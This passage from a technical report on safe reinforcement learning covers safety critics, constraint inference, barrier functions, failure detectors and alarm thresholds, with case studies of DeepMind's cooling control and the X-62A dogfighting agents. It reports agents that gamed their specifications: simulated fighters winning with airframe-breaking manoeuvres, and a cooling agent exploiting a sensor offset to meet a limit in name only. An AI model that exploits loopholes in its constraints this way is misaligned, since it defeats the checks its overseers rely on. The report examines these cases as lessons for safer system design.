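| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 20,000 | 896 |
| Real surgical robot avoiding obstacles | 6,000 | 649 |

The critic learned from these recordings, as did a recovery policy, which chooses actions that lower the critic's value. During learning, a separate task policy proposed each action. If the critic's value for that action exceeded a threshold, the recovery policy acted instead. The critic and the recovery policy continued to learn from new data.

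The team measured the ratio of completed tasks to violations. It was 2 to 20 times as high as that of the next best method in simulation, and 3 times as high on the surgical robot. The ratio excludes the deliberate violations in the recordings, but every method with a critic received the same recordings. The system did much worse without first training on them. In the block-lifting task, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good results. Those steps contained only about 18 violations, assuming the same share of violations as in the full set.

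The remaining violations had different causes. When the simulated gripper toppled a block in the task without the moving arm, the recovery policy was already in control in at least 95% of cases, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery had failed or started too late. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was never in control during a violation, so the critic had missed the danger. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest calling a human supervisor where recovery is hard to learn, but this would not help with dangers that the critic misses.

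The choice of γ and threshold can itself make warnings late. In the first navigation task, γ was 0.8 and the threshold 0.3. If contact is certain in k steps, the critic's value is 0.8ᵏ, which exceeds 0.3 only when five or fewer steps remain. A vehicle that makes ten decisions per second at 10 m/s and needs 10 m to stop would get its first warning 5 m from the wall. A higher γ gives earlier warnings, but the team found that if γ is too high, the risk spreads over so much of the map that safe and unsafe places become hard to tell apart.

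Even the failure labels can be unreliable. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robot records only partial and noisy traces of what happened, so failures are hard to diagnose. For the surgical robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues had to train another network to detect collisions from the robot's readings.

### Overestimating risk where data are thin

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* describes the other 2020 design, which needs no prepared failures. It reverses Conservative Q-Learning, so that training raises the estimated risk of actions that the data support poorly. It minimises

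α · (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions) · (−1) + ½ · (Q − target)²

Suppose that in some state the policy now chooses to keep its speed 30% of the time, but keeping speed makes up only 10% of the actions recorded there. If the critic can fit each action separately, its risk estimate for keeping speed exceeds the target by α · (0.3 − 0.1)/0.1, which is 0.2 when α = 0.1. For braking, which makes up 70% of the policy's choices and 90% of the data, the estimate falls below the target by about 0.02. The method therefore overestimates risk on average over the policy's choices, but it can slightly underestimate the risk of a familiar action.

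Before each step, the agent draws an action from its policy and accepts it if the estimated risk is below a threshold. Otherwise it draws again, up to 100 times, and if no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. In five simulated tasks, including pushing a block and walking on four legs, this reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. Some failures are unavoidable if the agent starts without data and its only safety signal is a failure. Under the paper's theory, the total number of failures can grow with the square root of the number of steps, provided the permitted failure rate shrinks over time, so a hundred times as much experience could bring ten times as many failures.

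More recent systems still use learned estimates of this kind, usually as filters (Oh et al., 2025; Wu et al., 2026).

### Inferring limits from what people avoid

Another approach tries to learn about danger from recordings that contain none. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the constraints that best explain why people passed up better-paid options. They assume that a demonstrator prefers runs with a high reward R but chooses partly at random:

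P(run) = exp(R(run)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(R) over all permitted runs. Forbidding a run that nobody chose makes Z smaller, so the recorded runs become more probable. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the search as greedy, which means that it starts with no constraints and repeatedly adds the one that raises this probability most.

Suppose the vehicle can start braking at 25, 20, 15 or 8 m, with rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 for arriving sooner. The driver always brakes at 20 m.

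| Forbidden braking points | Probability of braking at 20 m |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| 8 m | 24% |
| 8 m and 15 m | 73% |
| 8 m, 15 m and 25 m | 100% |

Adding any constraint that the driver happened to respect improves the fit, so without a further rule the algorithm would forbid everything the driver did not do. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the usual remedy of weighing the improvement against the number of constraints. If each new constraint has to raise the logarithm of the probability by at least 0.5, the algorithm stops after forbidding braking at 8 m and 15 m. It is right about 8 m but wrong about 15 m, where the vehicle would stop with 5 m to spare.

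A driver who avoids stopping close to walls may be obeying a constraint or may just dislike stopping there. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this ambiguity as the reason most methods assume that the reward is known. A human driver's reward is rarely known.

Different constraints can also fit the same behaviour even if the reward is known. "Never come within 8 m of the wall" and "never exceed 9 m/s within 18 m of the wall" both allow braking at 20 m and forbid it at 15 m. But the first would stop the vehicle from approaching a loading bay at walking pace, while the second would allow it to hit the wall at 8 m/s. Determining which is right requires recordings of slow approaches.

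Scobee and Sastry tested their method on simulated behaviour and on recordings of people walking round an obstacle. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) is a more recent paper on the problem. Inferred constraints can suggest rules for an engineer to check, but they are weak evidence of where danger begins.

### Barrier functions from safe recordings

If engineers know how the machine moves, they can learn more from safe demonstrations. *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Robey, Hu and colleagues, 2020) describes how to learn the function h that a barrier filter needs. h must be positive at the recorded states and negative in a layer around them. At each recorded state, the expert's action must also satisfy the limit on how fast h may fall.

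These checks cover only individual points, so the method uses Lipschitz constants, as SafeOpt does, to extend them to the states in between. If h is at least 0.5 at every recorded state and changes by at most 2 per metre, it must be positive within 0.25 m of each one. Covering 30 m of road then takes 60 evenly spaced recordings. A machine with six such variables would need 60⁶, or about 47 billion, to cover every combination, although it would need fewer if its safe states filled only a small part of that space.

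The resulting region is safe but reflects the demonstrator's caution. If the recorded driver always brakes at 25 m, the learned function classifies a vehicle at 12 m and 10 m/s as unsafe because nobody demonstrated that state, even though full braking would still prevent a collision.

In *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021) allow for errors in the model of the machine and in its measurements, as long as engineers can state how large both kinds of error can be. They tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA, including tests with camera images. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) combines barrier functions with constraint inference, and *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*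 (2026) uses them in imitation learning.

### Asking people about imagined accidents

People can also judge accidents that have not happened. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, tested this in a 3D computer game where an agent collects apples on a platform without falling off. They used a method called ReQueST:

1. Twenty contractors explored the game for 160 hours in total, trying to avoid the edge. Their 15,000 recordings trained a network to predict what the agent would see after each action.
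2. This learned simulator generated short videos from random actions. A contractor drew a curve for each of 500 videos, with high values near apples and negative values near the edge, and a second network learned to predict these curves.
3. The team searched for action sequences that the second network rated especially high or low, and a contractor judged 200 of the resulting videos. This exposed mistakes that an agent could otherwise have exploited. The two rounds of judging took ten hours.
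4. In the real game, the agent imagined 128 random sequences of 100 steps, chose the one with the best predicted rating, carried out half of it and planned again.

An agent trained with a standard learning algorithm fell off the platform more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them mistakes by the contractors. When the team removed the recordings that contained falls and repeated the whole process, the finished agent was about as safe, so it had learned to stay away from the edge without any recorded fall. The ReQueST agent performed worse at the task, eating two of the three apples on average, while the standard agent ate all three.

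This is good evidence that human judgement can replace some failures, but the task was favourable because the danger was visible and the agent could approach it gradually. Rahtz and colleagues give the contrasting example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where safe and unsafe states are almost the same. Their second network also judged single images, and a wall 12 m away looks the same in an image whether the agent is moving at 2 m/s or 10 m/s. The planner could make up for this only if it looked far enough ahead. The method also requires people who can recognise the danger and someone who can explore safely, and safe exploration is harder with a helicopter than with a game.

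### Detectors for robot policies

Since 2025, researchers have also built detectors that warn when a general robot policy is about to fail at a task. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) introduces FAIL-Detect, a detector trained only on successful runs. It scores how unusual each moment of a new run is compared with those successes, and raises an alarm when the score is too high.

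In simulation, FAIL-Detect reached a balanced accuracy of about 76%, averaged over the best results of several kinds of score. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raise no alarm, so guessing gives 50%. On average, the alarms came before a successful run would have finished. This is a useful result for a detector that has never seen a failure, but it detects what is unusual, which is not always what is dangerous. It may raise an alarm when a vehicle stops safely 3 m closer to the wall than usual, and may miss a wet road that looks dry.

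*SAFE* (2025) trains a detector on both successful and failed runs. The detector uses the internal activity of a vision-language-action model to predict how likely the robot is to fail. The method assumes that signs of failure look similar across tasks, so failures at one task can help detect failures at another. In simulation and on real robots, the detector balanced accuracy and early warning better than the other methods compared, including on tasks left out of its training. This approach suits robots whose failures are minor, such as dropping a cup, and can be repeated a few hundred times. It leaves open whether minor failures resemble those too harmful to record.

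### Setting the alarm threshold

Both detectors use conformal prediction, with which Nath and colleagues limited their world model's errors, to decide when a score is high enough for an alarm. In its simplest form, the method sets the threshold as follows:

1. Set aside n successful runs that played no part in training, and note the highest score in each.
2. Choose the share of successful runs, α, that may set off a false alarm.
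3. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and use number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.

With 99 runs and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th-lowest score. If a new successful run comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the probability is 5%. That probability is the same for any detector, however poor. FAIL-Detect varies the threshold over the course of a run, because a score that is normal at the start may be alarming near the end.

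The conformal prediction guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. A detector that gives random scores can also keep false alarms to 5%, but it misses about 95% of failures. Using conformal prediction to limit misses to 1% requires at least 99 recorded failures, with the threshold set at the lowest of their scores, so the method still needs dangerous examples.

Distribution shift breaks this guarantee, as it does for the planner of Nath and colleagues. Suppose the scores of successful runs follow a normal distribution and the threshold allows 5% false alarms. If rain raises all scores by one standard deviation, the false alarm rate rises to 26%. If a new camera lowers them by the same amount, the rate drops to 0.4%, but the scores of failing runs have probably dropped too, so the detector misses more failures. Retraining the policy can also shift the scores in either direction.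 In Road Runner, the Blocker failed after the agent had learned a new way to get itself killed.

### How many dangerous cases a test needs

Suppose a safety model faces n independent dangerous cases and recognises all of them. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

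The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the model detects the danger in all 300 dangerous test cases, the result supports a claim that it misses at most 1% of dangers. A claim of at most 0.01% requires 30,000 cases. If the model misses one danger, the 1% claim requires about 474 cases instead of 300.

The test cases must be independent and resemble the dangers that the model will meet. Three hundred images from one approach to the wall are closer to one case than to 300. Only dangerous cases test the miss rate, so a million uneventful kilometres may include none that do. If an independent dangerous moment occurs every 1,000 seconds, collecting 30,000 of them takes almost a year of continuous driving.

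Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same rule to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Waymo's nearly 200 million miles fall short of that total, and its software changed along the way, so those miles did not all test the same system. Less serious crashes are more common and give an answer sooner, but they show how often people die only if the two are closely related.

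### Why most alarms are false

A model can be accurate and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one step in 10,000 is dangerous, and the model detects 99% of dangerous steps but also raises an alarm on 1% of safe ones. In a million steps:

| | Number of steps | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 100 | 99 |
| Safe | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about one in 100, are real. At ten decisions per second, the vehicle raises a false alarm about every ten seconds. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

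Waiting for several alarms in a row reduces false alarms less than it would if errors were independent, because errors in neighbouring steps usually have the same cause, such as a shadow that looks like a wall, and often repeat. With independent errors, three consecutive false alarms would begin only about once in a million steps, and the model would still detect 97% of dangers. Waiting two extra steps also delays the response by 0.2 seconds, in which the vehicle travels 2 m. Uber's one-second delay in the Tempe crash was an extreme version of this approach.

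The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what each alarm triggers. If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as easing off the accelerator, it is worth easing off at every alarm even if only one in 100 is real, provided that easing off prevents the collision. But calling a human supervisor every ten seconds would not work, because the supervisor would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

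## Two programmes that combined the methods: data-centre cooling and a fighter aircraft

Engineers can combine several of these methods so that one makes up for the weaknesses of another. Google did this when it gave a learned system control of cooling in its data centres, as did the US Air Force when it let learned agents fly the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, in mock dogfights. A cooling plant responds to most changes over minutes, whereas an aircraft in a dogfight can get into danger within a second or two. This difference largely determined how much each programme could explore on the real machine.

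### From recommendations to direct control

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind trained neural networks on sensor records from Google's data centres to predict how changes to the cooling equipment would affect energy use. According to MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge of keeping its data centers*, other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so that the system could rule out changes that would take a data centre beyond its operating limits.

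At this stage the system only made recommendations, and data-centre managers decided whether to carry them out. Each recommendation they accepted could show how the plant responded to settings that its usual rules would not have produced. DeepMind announced a 40% cut in the cooling bill, and MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports a similar cut in the energy used for cooling.

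Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that operators learned from the recommendations, for example to spread the load over more equipment, but found that carrying them out took too much effort. Google therefore let the system control the cooling directly in several data centres. Every five minutes it reads thousands of sensors, predicts the effects of possible actions and sends the best permitted one to the plant. Each action has to pass several checks:

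1. The system estimates the uncertainty of each possible action, out of billions, and discards those with low confidence.
2. It compares the best remaining actions with a list of limits that the operators have set.
3. The local control system in the data centre compares the instruction with its own limits before carrying it out.
4. A monitor watches for violations and switches the plant to a neutral state if one occurs.

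Operators can also end AI control at any time, and the plant's conventional rules then take over gradually. Google calls the second and third steps "two-layer verification", which here means checking each action against limits, not proving that the controller is safe. The third step matters most if the networks are wrong, because the local system does not use their predictions. The first step is weaker protection, since networks can make wrong predictions with high confidence in conditions that were rare in their training data.

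Google also restricted the system to a narrower range of settings than the plant could use, accepting smaller savings, and planned to widen the range later. Direct control improved efficiency by 12% at first and by about 30% after nine months. Gamble and Gao measured the improvement by comparing the energy used per unit of cooling with the figure before AI control.

A historical baseline cannot separate the controller's effect from changes in weather, equipment or computing load. Part of the rise from 12% to 30% may be seasonal, because the published curve starts in September and the system's methods included using winter conditions to produce colder water. Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to additional data. They do not report how many data centres took part, how often the monitor or an operator ended AI control, or how many limits the system broke.

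It is also uncertain whether the data-centre system used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as a confirmed case, because it may have used predictive control, which plans with a model of the plant. However, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues at DeepMind, Google and Trane, 2022) describes its reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres.

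### Exploring in two occupied buildings

Luo and colleagues tested that algorithm at two sites with Trane Technologies, which supplies building-management systems. One was a cooling plant for several university buildings, and the other served a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The agent controlled 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps running, and made a decision every five minutes.

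The first data came from less than a year of operation under the plant's conventional rules. These records had poor coverage because the rules were deterministic and never changed many of the settings. A network trained on them could predict energy use quite well from the weather and the building's load while ignoring the agent's actions. That made it useless for choosing between actions, even though its average error was low.

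The team found this fault by changing one action at a time in the network's input and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. For instance, when a building needs about 700 kW of cooling, running two chillers takes more electricity than running one, but at 2,800 kW it takes less. Giving the network fewer, carefully chosen inputs helped, but some relationships, such as the effect of the number of pumps, did not appear until the team trained only on data from the agent's own control. There was about ten times as much data from the conventional rules, but the agent's data contained the variation needed to learn these relationships. The team had no accurate simulator, so this variation had to come from the real plant.

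The agent chose its actions as follows. It first generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that met 59 limits on its actions. Ten networks then predicted energy use and 24 other quantities, such as water temperature, over the next 15 minutes. If μ is the average prediction for one of these quantities, σ the standard deviation across the ten networks and u the upper limit, an action was permitted only if

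μ + σ ≤ u

For example, if the water may not exceed 7.2 °C, a prediction of 7.0 °C passes with σ = 0.1 but not with σ = 0.4.

The agent chose only among actions that passed the test above. In 95% of decisions, it took the action with the lowest predicted energy use plus σ, where σ now measures the uncertainty about energy use. In the other 5% it explored, choosing at random but favouring actions with a low predicted energy use minus σ. Suppose setting A is predicted to use 500 kW with σ = 10, and setting B 505 kW with σ = 40. The sums are 510 and 545, so the agent normally picks A. When it explores, the differences are 490 and 465, so it favours B, which might turn out to use less energy.

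At 288 decisions a day, this comes to about 14 exploratory actions. The team retrained the networks daily, so the next day's policy could use the results.

The filter's predictions were learned, so it could not guarantee that the 24 limits on measured quantities would be met. The building managers accepted small violations. If a violation was too large, or no action passed every test, the conventional rules took over. Either company could also switch the agent off, and, as in the original Simplex design, a person had to switch it back on. The building-management system could alter an action before passing it to the equipment.

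Writing down the limits was difficult. Managers could easily recognise an unacceptable situation, but they had never had to list all such situations in mathematical form. Some limits contradicted each other and left no permitted action. Others were so tight that they ruled out actions that were routine under the conventional rules, so the team worked with Trane to relax them.

The limit on water temperature applied to a sensor in the common supply pipe, which read about 1.1 °C lower than the sensors in the chillers. The agent learned to set the chillers 1.1 °C above the nominal limit, which saved energy and still satisfied the constraint. If the sensor in the common pipe had been the faulty one, the agent would have supplied water that was too warm without any recorded violation.

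Each experiment ran for three months, with the agent and the conventional rules controlling the plant on alternate days. The team discarded data from the two hours after each handover and compared the controllers only at similar outdoor temperatures and loads. The agent used about 13% less energy in the mixed-use building and 9% less at the university, and it kept within the limits about as often as the conventional rules did.

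This is stronger evidence than the data-centre figures, because both controllers ran the same plant in the same season. Trane had also improved the conventional rules before the comparison, so the savings over an ordinary plant might be larger. But the agent saved less in hot weather and at high load, and the experiments took place between the hot and cold seasons, so the figures may not hold for a whole year. Luo and colleagues did not have time to test the parts of their method separately, and they do not report how often the conventional rules had to take over. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the evidence as two field experiments, not a broad and lasting deployment.

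### From simulated dogfights to a real F-16

An untrained agent could not safely practise dogfighting in a real aircraft, so the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, began its Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019 with simulators. In August 2020, teams entered their agents in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated competition. The winning agent then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes an entry that learned several policies for different parts of a fight and switched between them.

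In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, programme manager Ryan Hefron said the agents had taught themselves in "billions" of simulated runs, not from reports of human engagements. The early simulations had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure, so an agent could win with manoeuvres that would break a real F-16. The team added structural limits before any live flight.

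Agents then had to pass tests in software, followed by tests that connected them to real flight hardware. The test pilot Search (2025), in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, describes months of planning with dozens of organisations. He also notes that the agents received their opponent's position and movements directly, as fewer than 100 numbers, and did not have to find it with radar or cameras. The flights could show whether the simulated aircraft behaved like the real one, but not whether an agent could cope with faulty perception.

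The first live flights took place in December 2022. Edwards AFB's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports 12 flights in 16 days, which the programme shared with a second Air Force programme on longer-range combat. The agents controlled a real aircraft but fought simulated opponents, so they could misjudge an approach without causing a collision. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) quotes Hefron as saying that the team met no major problems but found differences from the simulations.

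### Safeguards that stayed the same while the agents changed

The X-62A has two seats, and safety pilots on board could disconnect the agent independently of its software. The aircraft also has an automatic system of "safety trips" from the late 1990s. The Air Current reports that this system monitors over 200 limits and stayed unchanged when the Air Force upgraded the aircraft's computers for machine learning. The publication also reports that the agents had control only under tight restrictions.

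These safeguards let engineers fly an agent, update it with the flight data and fly the new version within hours. An official in the second programme credited the design of the safety trips for this speed. The reasoning is the same as in Simplex. Engineers also used the flight data to correct the aircraft models that simulated training depended on.

Some corrections came from the pilots' judgement. Shield AI, one of the participating companies, recalls in *Autonomy for the World* that its agent approached opponents too aggressively before a simulated gunshot. Pilots suggested limiting the closing speed according to the distance, and engineers added this rule to the agent's training. The company reports immediate improvements in precision and safety but gives no figures.

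By September 2023, the agents were flying against F-16s with human pilots. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. The agents began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the two aircraft came within 610 m of each other at about 540 m/s. If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds from a collision, and a safety pilot might need about that long just to react.

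### What the safety statements cover

Officials say that the pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights (Kohler) and that the two pilots on board never had to take over (Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet*, 2024). Breaking Defense (2024) cites a DARPA video for the claim that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight, while Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports DARPA's claim as no violations of the training rules.

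These are encouraging results for such a dangerous exercise, but they come from the programme itself. The Air Force and DARPA did not say in their announcements how often the automatic safety trips intervened, so the record of the pilots' switch covers only part of the safeguards. Hefron declined to give the results of the dogfights, citing classification. Air & Space Forces Magazine places all 21 flights before the dogfights, but Defense News dates them from December 2022 to September 2023, the month of the first dogfight.

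Even if all 21 flights tested the same agent and none needed a takeover, the true takeover rate could be as high as about 13% per flight at 95% confidence. The agents changed between flights, so the evidence for any single version is weaker. The team also had no proof that the agents were safe. A Defense Department update quoted by DefenseScoop (2024) describes new ways to train and test agents to follow collision-avoidance and other rules "in advance of formal verification methods".

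### A filter in flight, and the programme in 2026

The dogfights continued in 2024, and that May the Secretary of the Air Force, Frank Kendall, rode in the aircraft while an agent flew it at more than 550 miles per hour, as Copp (2024), in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, reports. In September 2024 the X-62A also tested a safety filter called Guardrails. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe how it combines the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre, a level turn of 180 degrees:

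command = (1 − λ) · pilot's command + λ · backup command, with λ = exp(−β · max(0, h))

The filter predicts what would happen if the aircraft began the backup manoeuvre now, and h is the smallest margin to any limit during that manoeuvre. λ is close to 0 when the margin is large, leaving the pilot in control, and rises to 1 when no margin remains, giving control to the backup.

For the vehicle approaching the wall at 10 m/s, h is the distance that would be left after full braking. With β = 0.5 per metre and a proposal to keep the same speed, the filter would brake at 0.03 m/s² when the wall is 20 m away, 1.8 m/s² at 12 m and the full 5 m/s² at 10 m. Unlike a Simplex fallback, the filter takes control gradually, and it does not need to solve an optimisation problem at each step.

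Over five flights, human pilots deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and acceleration. The team reports success in all 14 tests, though the measured acceleration briefly exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. This overshoot was impossible in the team's simplified model of the aircraft, so a guarantee based on the model did not hold exactly in flight. The tests did not include a learned agent, which might look for weaknesses in the filter more persistently than a pilot would.

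The programme was still active in 2026. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) describes the Have Remy project, in which engineers again updated agents within hours and used lessons from flight to improve them. According to Aerospace America, the aim was to test whether the training method could bridge the gap between simulation and flight, and those involved agreed that it could.

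In April 2026, agents on the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept real aircraft, completing 27 intercepts in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). The agents no longer received all their information directly from the target, which begins to address the simplification that Search described. Parallel tests that month included an agent from an outside developer and stricter safety rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler) lists a new radar, more computing capacity and modern data links as the next additions to the aircraft.

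### Which lessons depend on speed

Google could begin with recommendations that people carried out, because a cooling system gives them time to consider each one. This is a good way to introduce a learned controller in a slow plant. It has no close equivalent in fast flight, because a safety pilot in a dogfight cannot approve every movement of the controls and can only stop the agent.

Luo and colleagues could explore on the real cooling system with a filter that was sometimes wrong, because the next measurement came five minutes later and slightly warm water did little harm. An aircraft that explored using similar predictions might hit another aircraft before anybody noticed the mistake. Its designers therefore did nearly all the exploration in simulation and used flights to find out where the simulation was wrong.

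The disadvantage of slow plants is that they produce little data. One building supplies 288 decisions a day, so collecting a million would take more than nine years, while a simulator can run billions of dogfights. With so few real trials, it is more important that they vary the right settings. The cooling team found this when its network learned almost nothing about the pumps from months of records in which their settings did not change.

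Both programmes kept a conventional safeguard in place while the learned part changed, daily in the buildings and sometimes within hours on the aircraft. In both, experts had to revise the limits after seeing what the agents did. The building managers relaxed limits that were too strict, and the pilots asked for a new one.

A slow response does not by itself make real exploration acceptable, however. The AI Clinician chose sepsis treatments every four hours, which gives doctors far more time to react than cooling-plant operators have. But if 5% of its doses were exploratory, some patients might die from them, and switching back to conventional treatment could not reverse those deaths.
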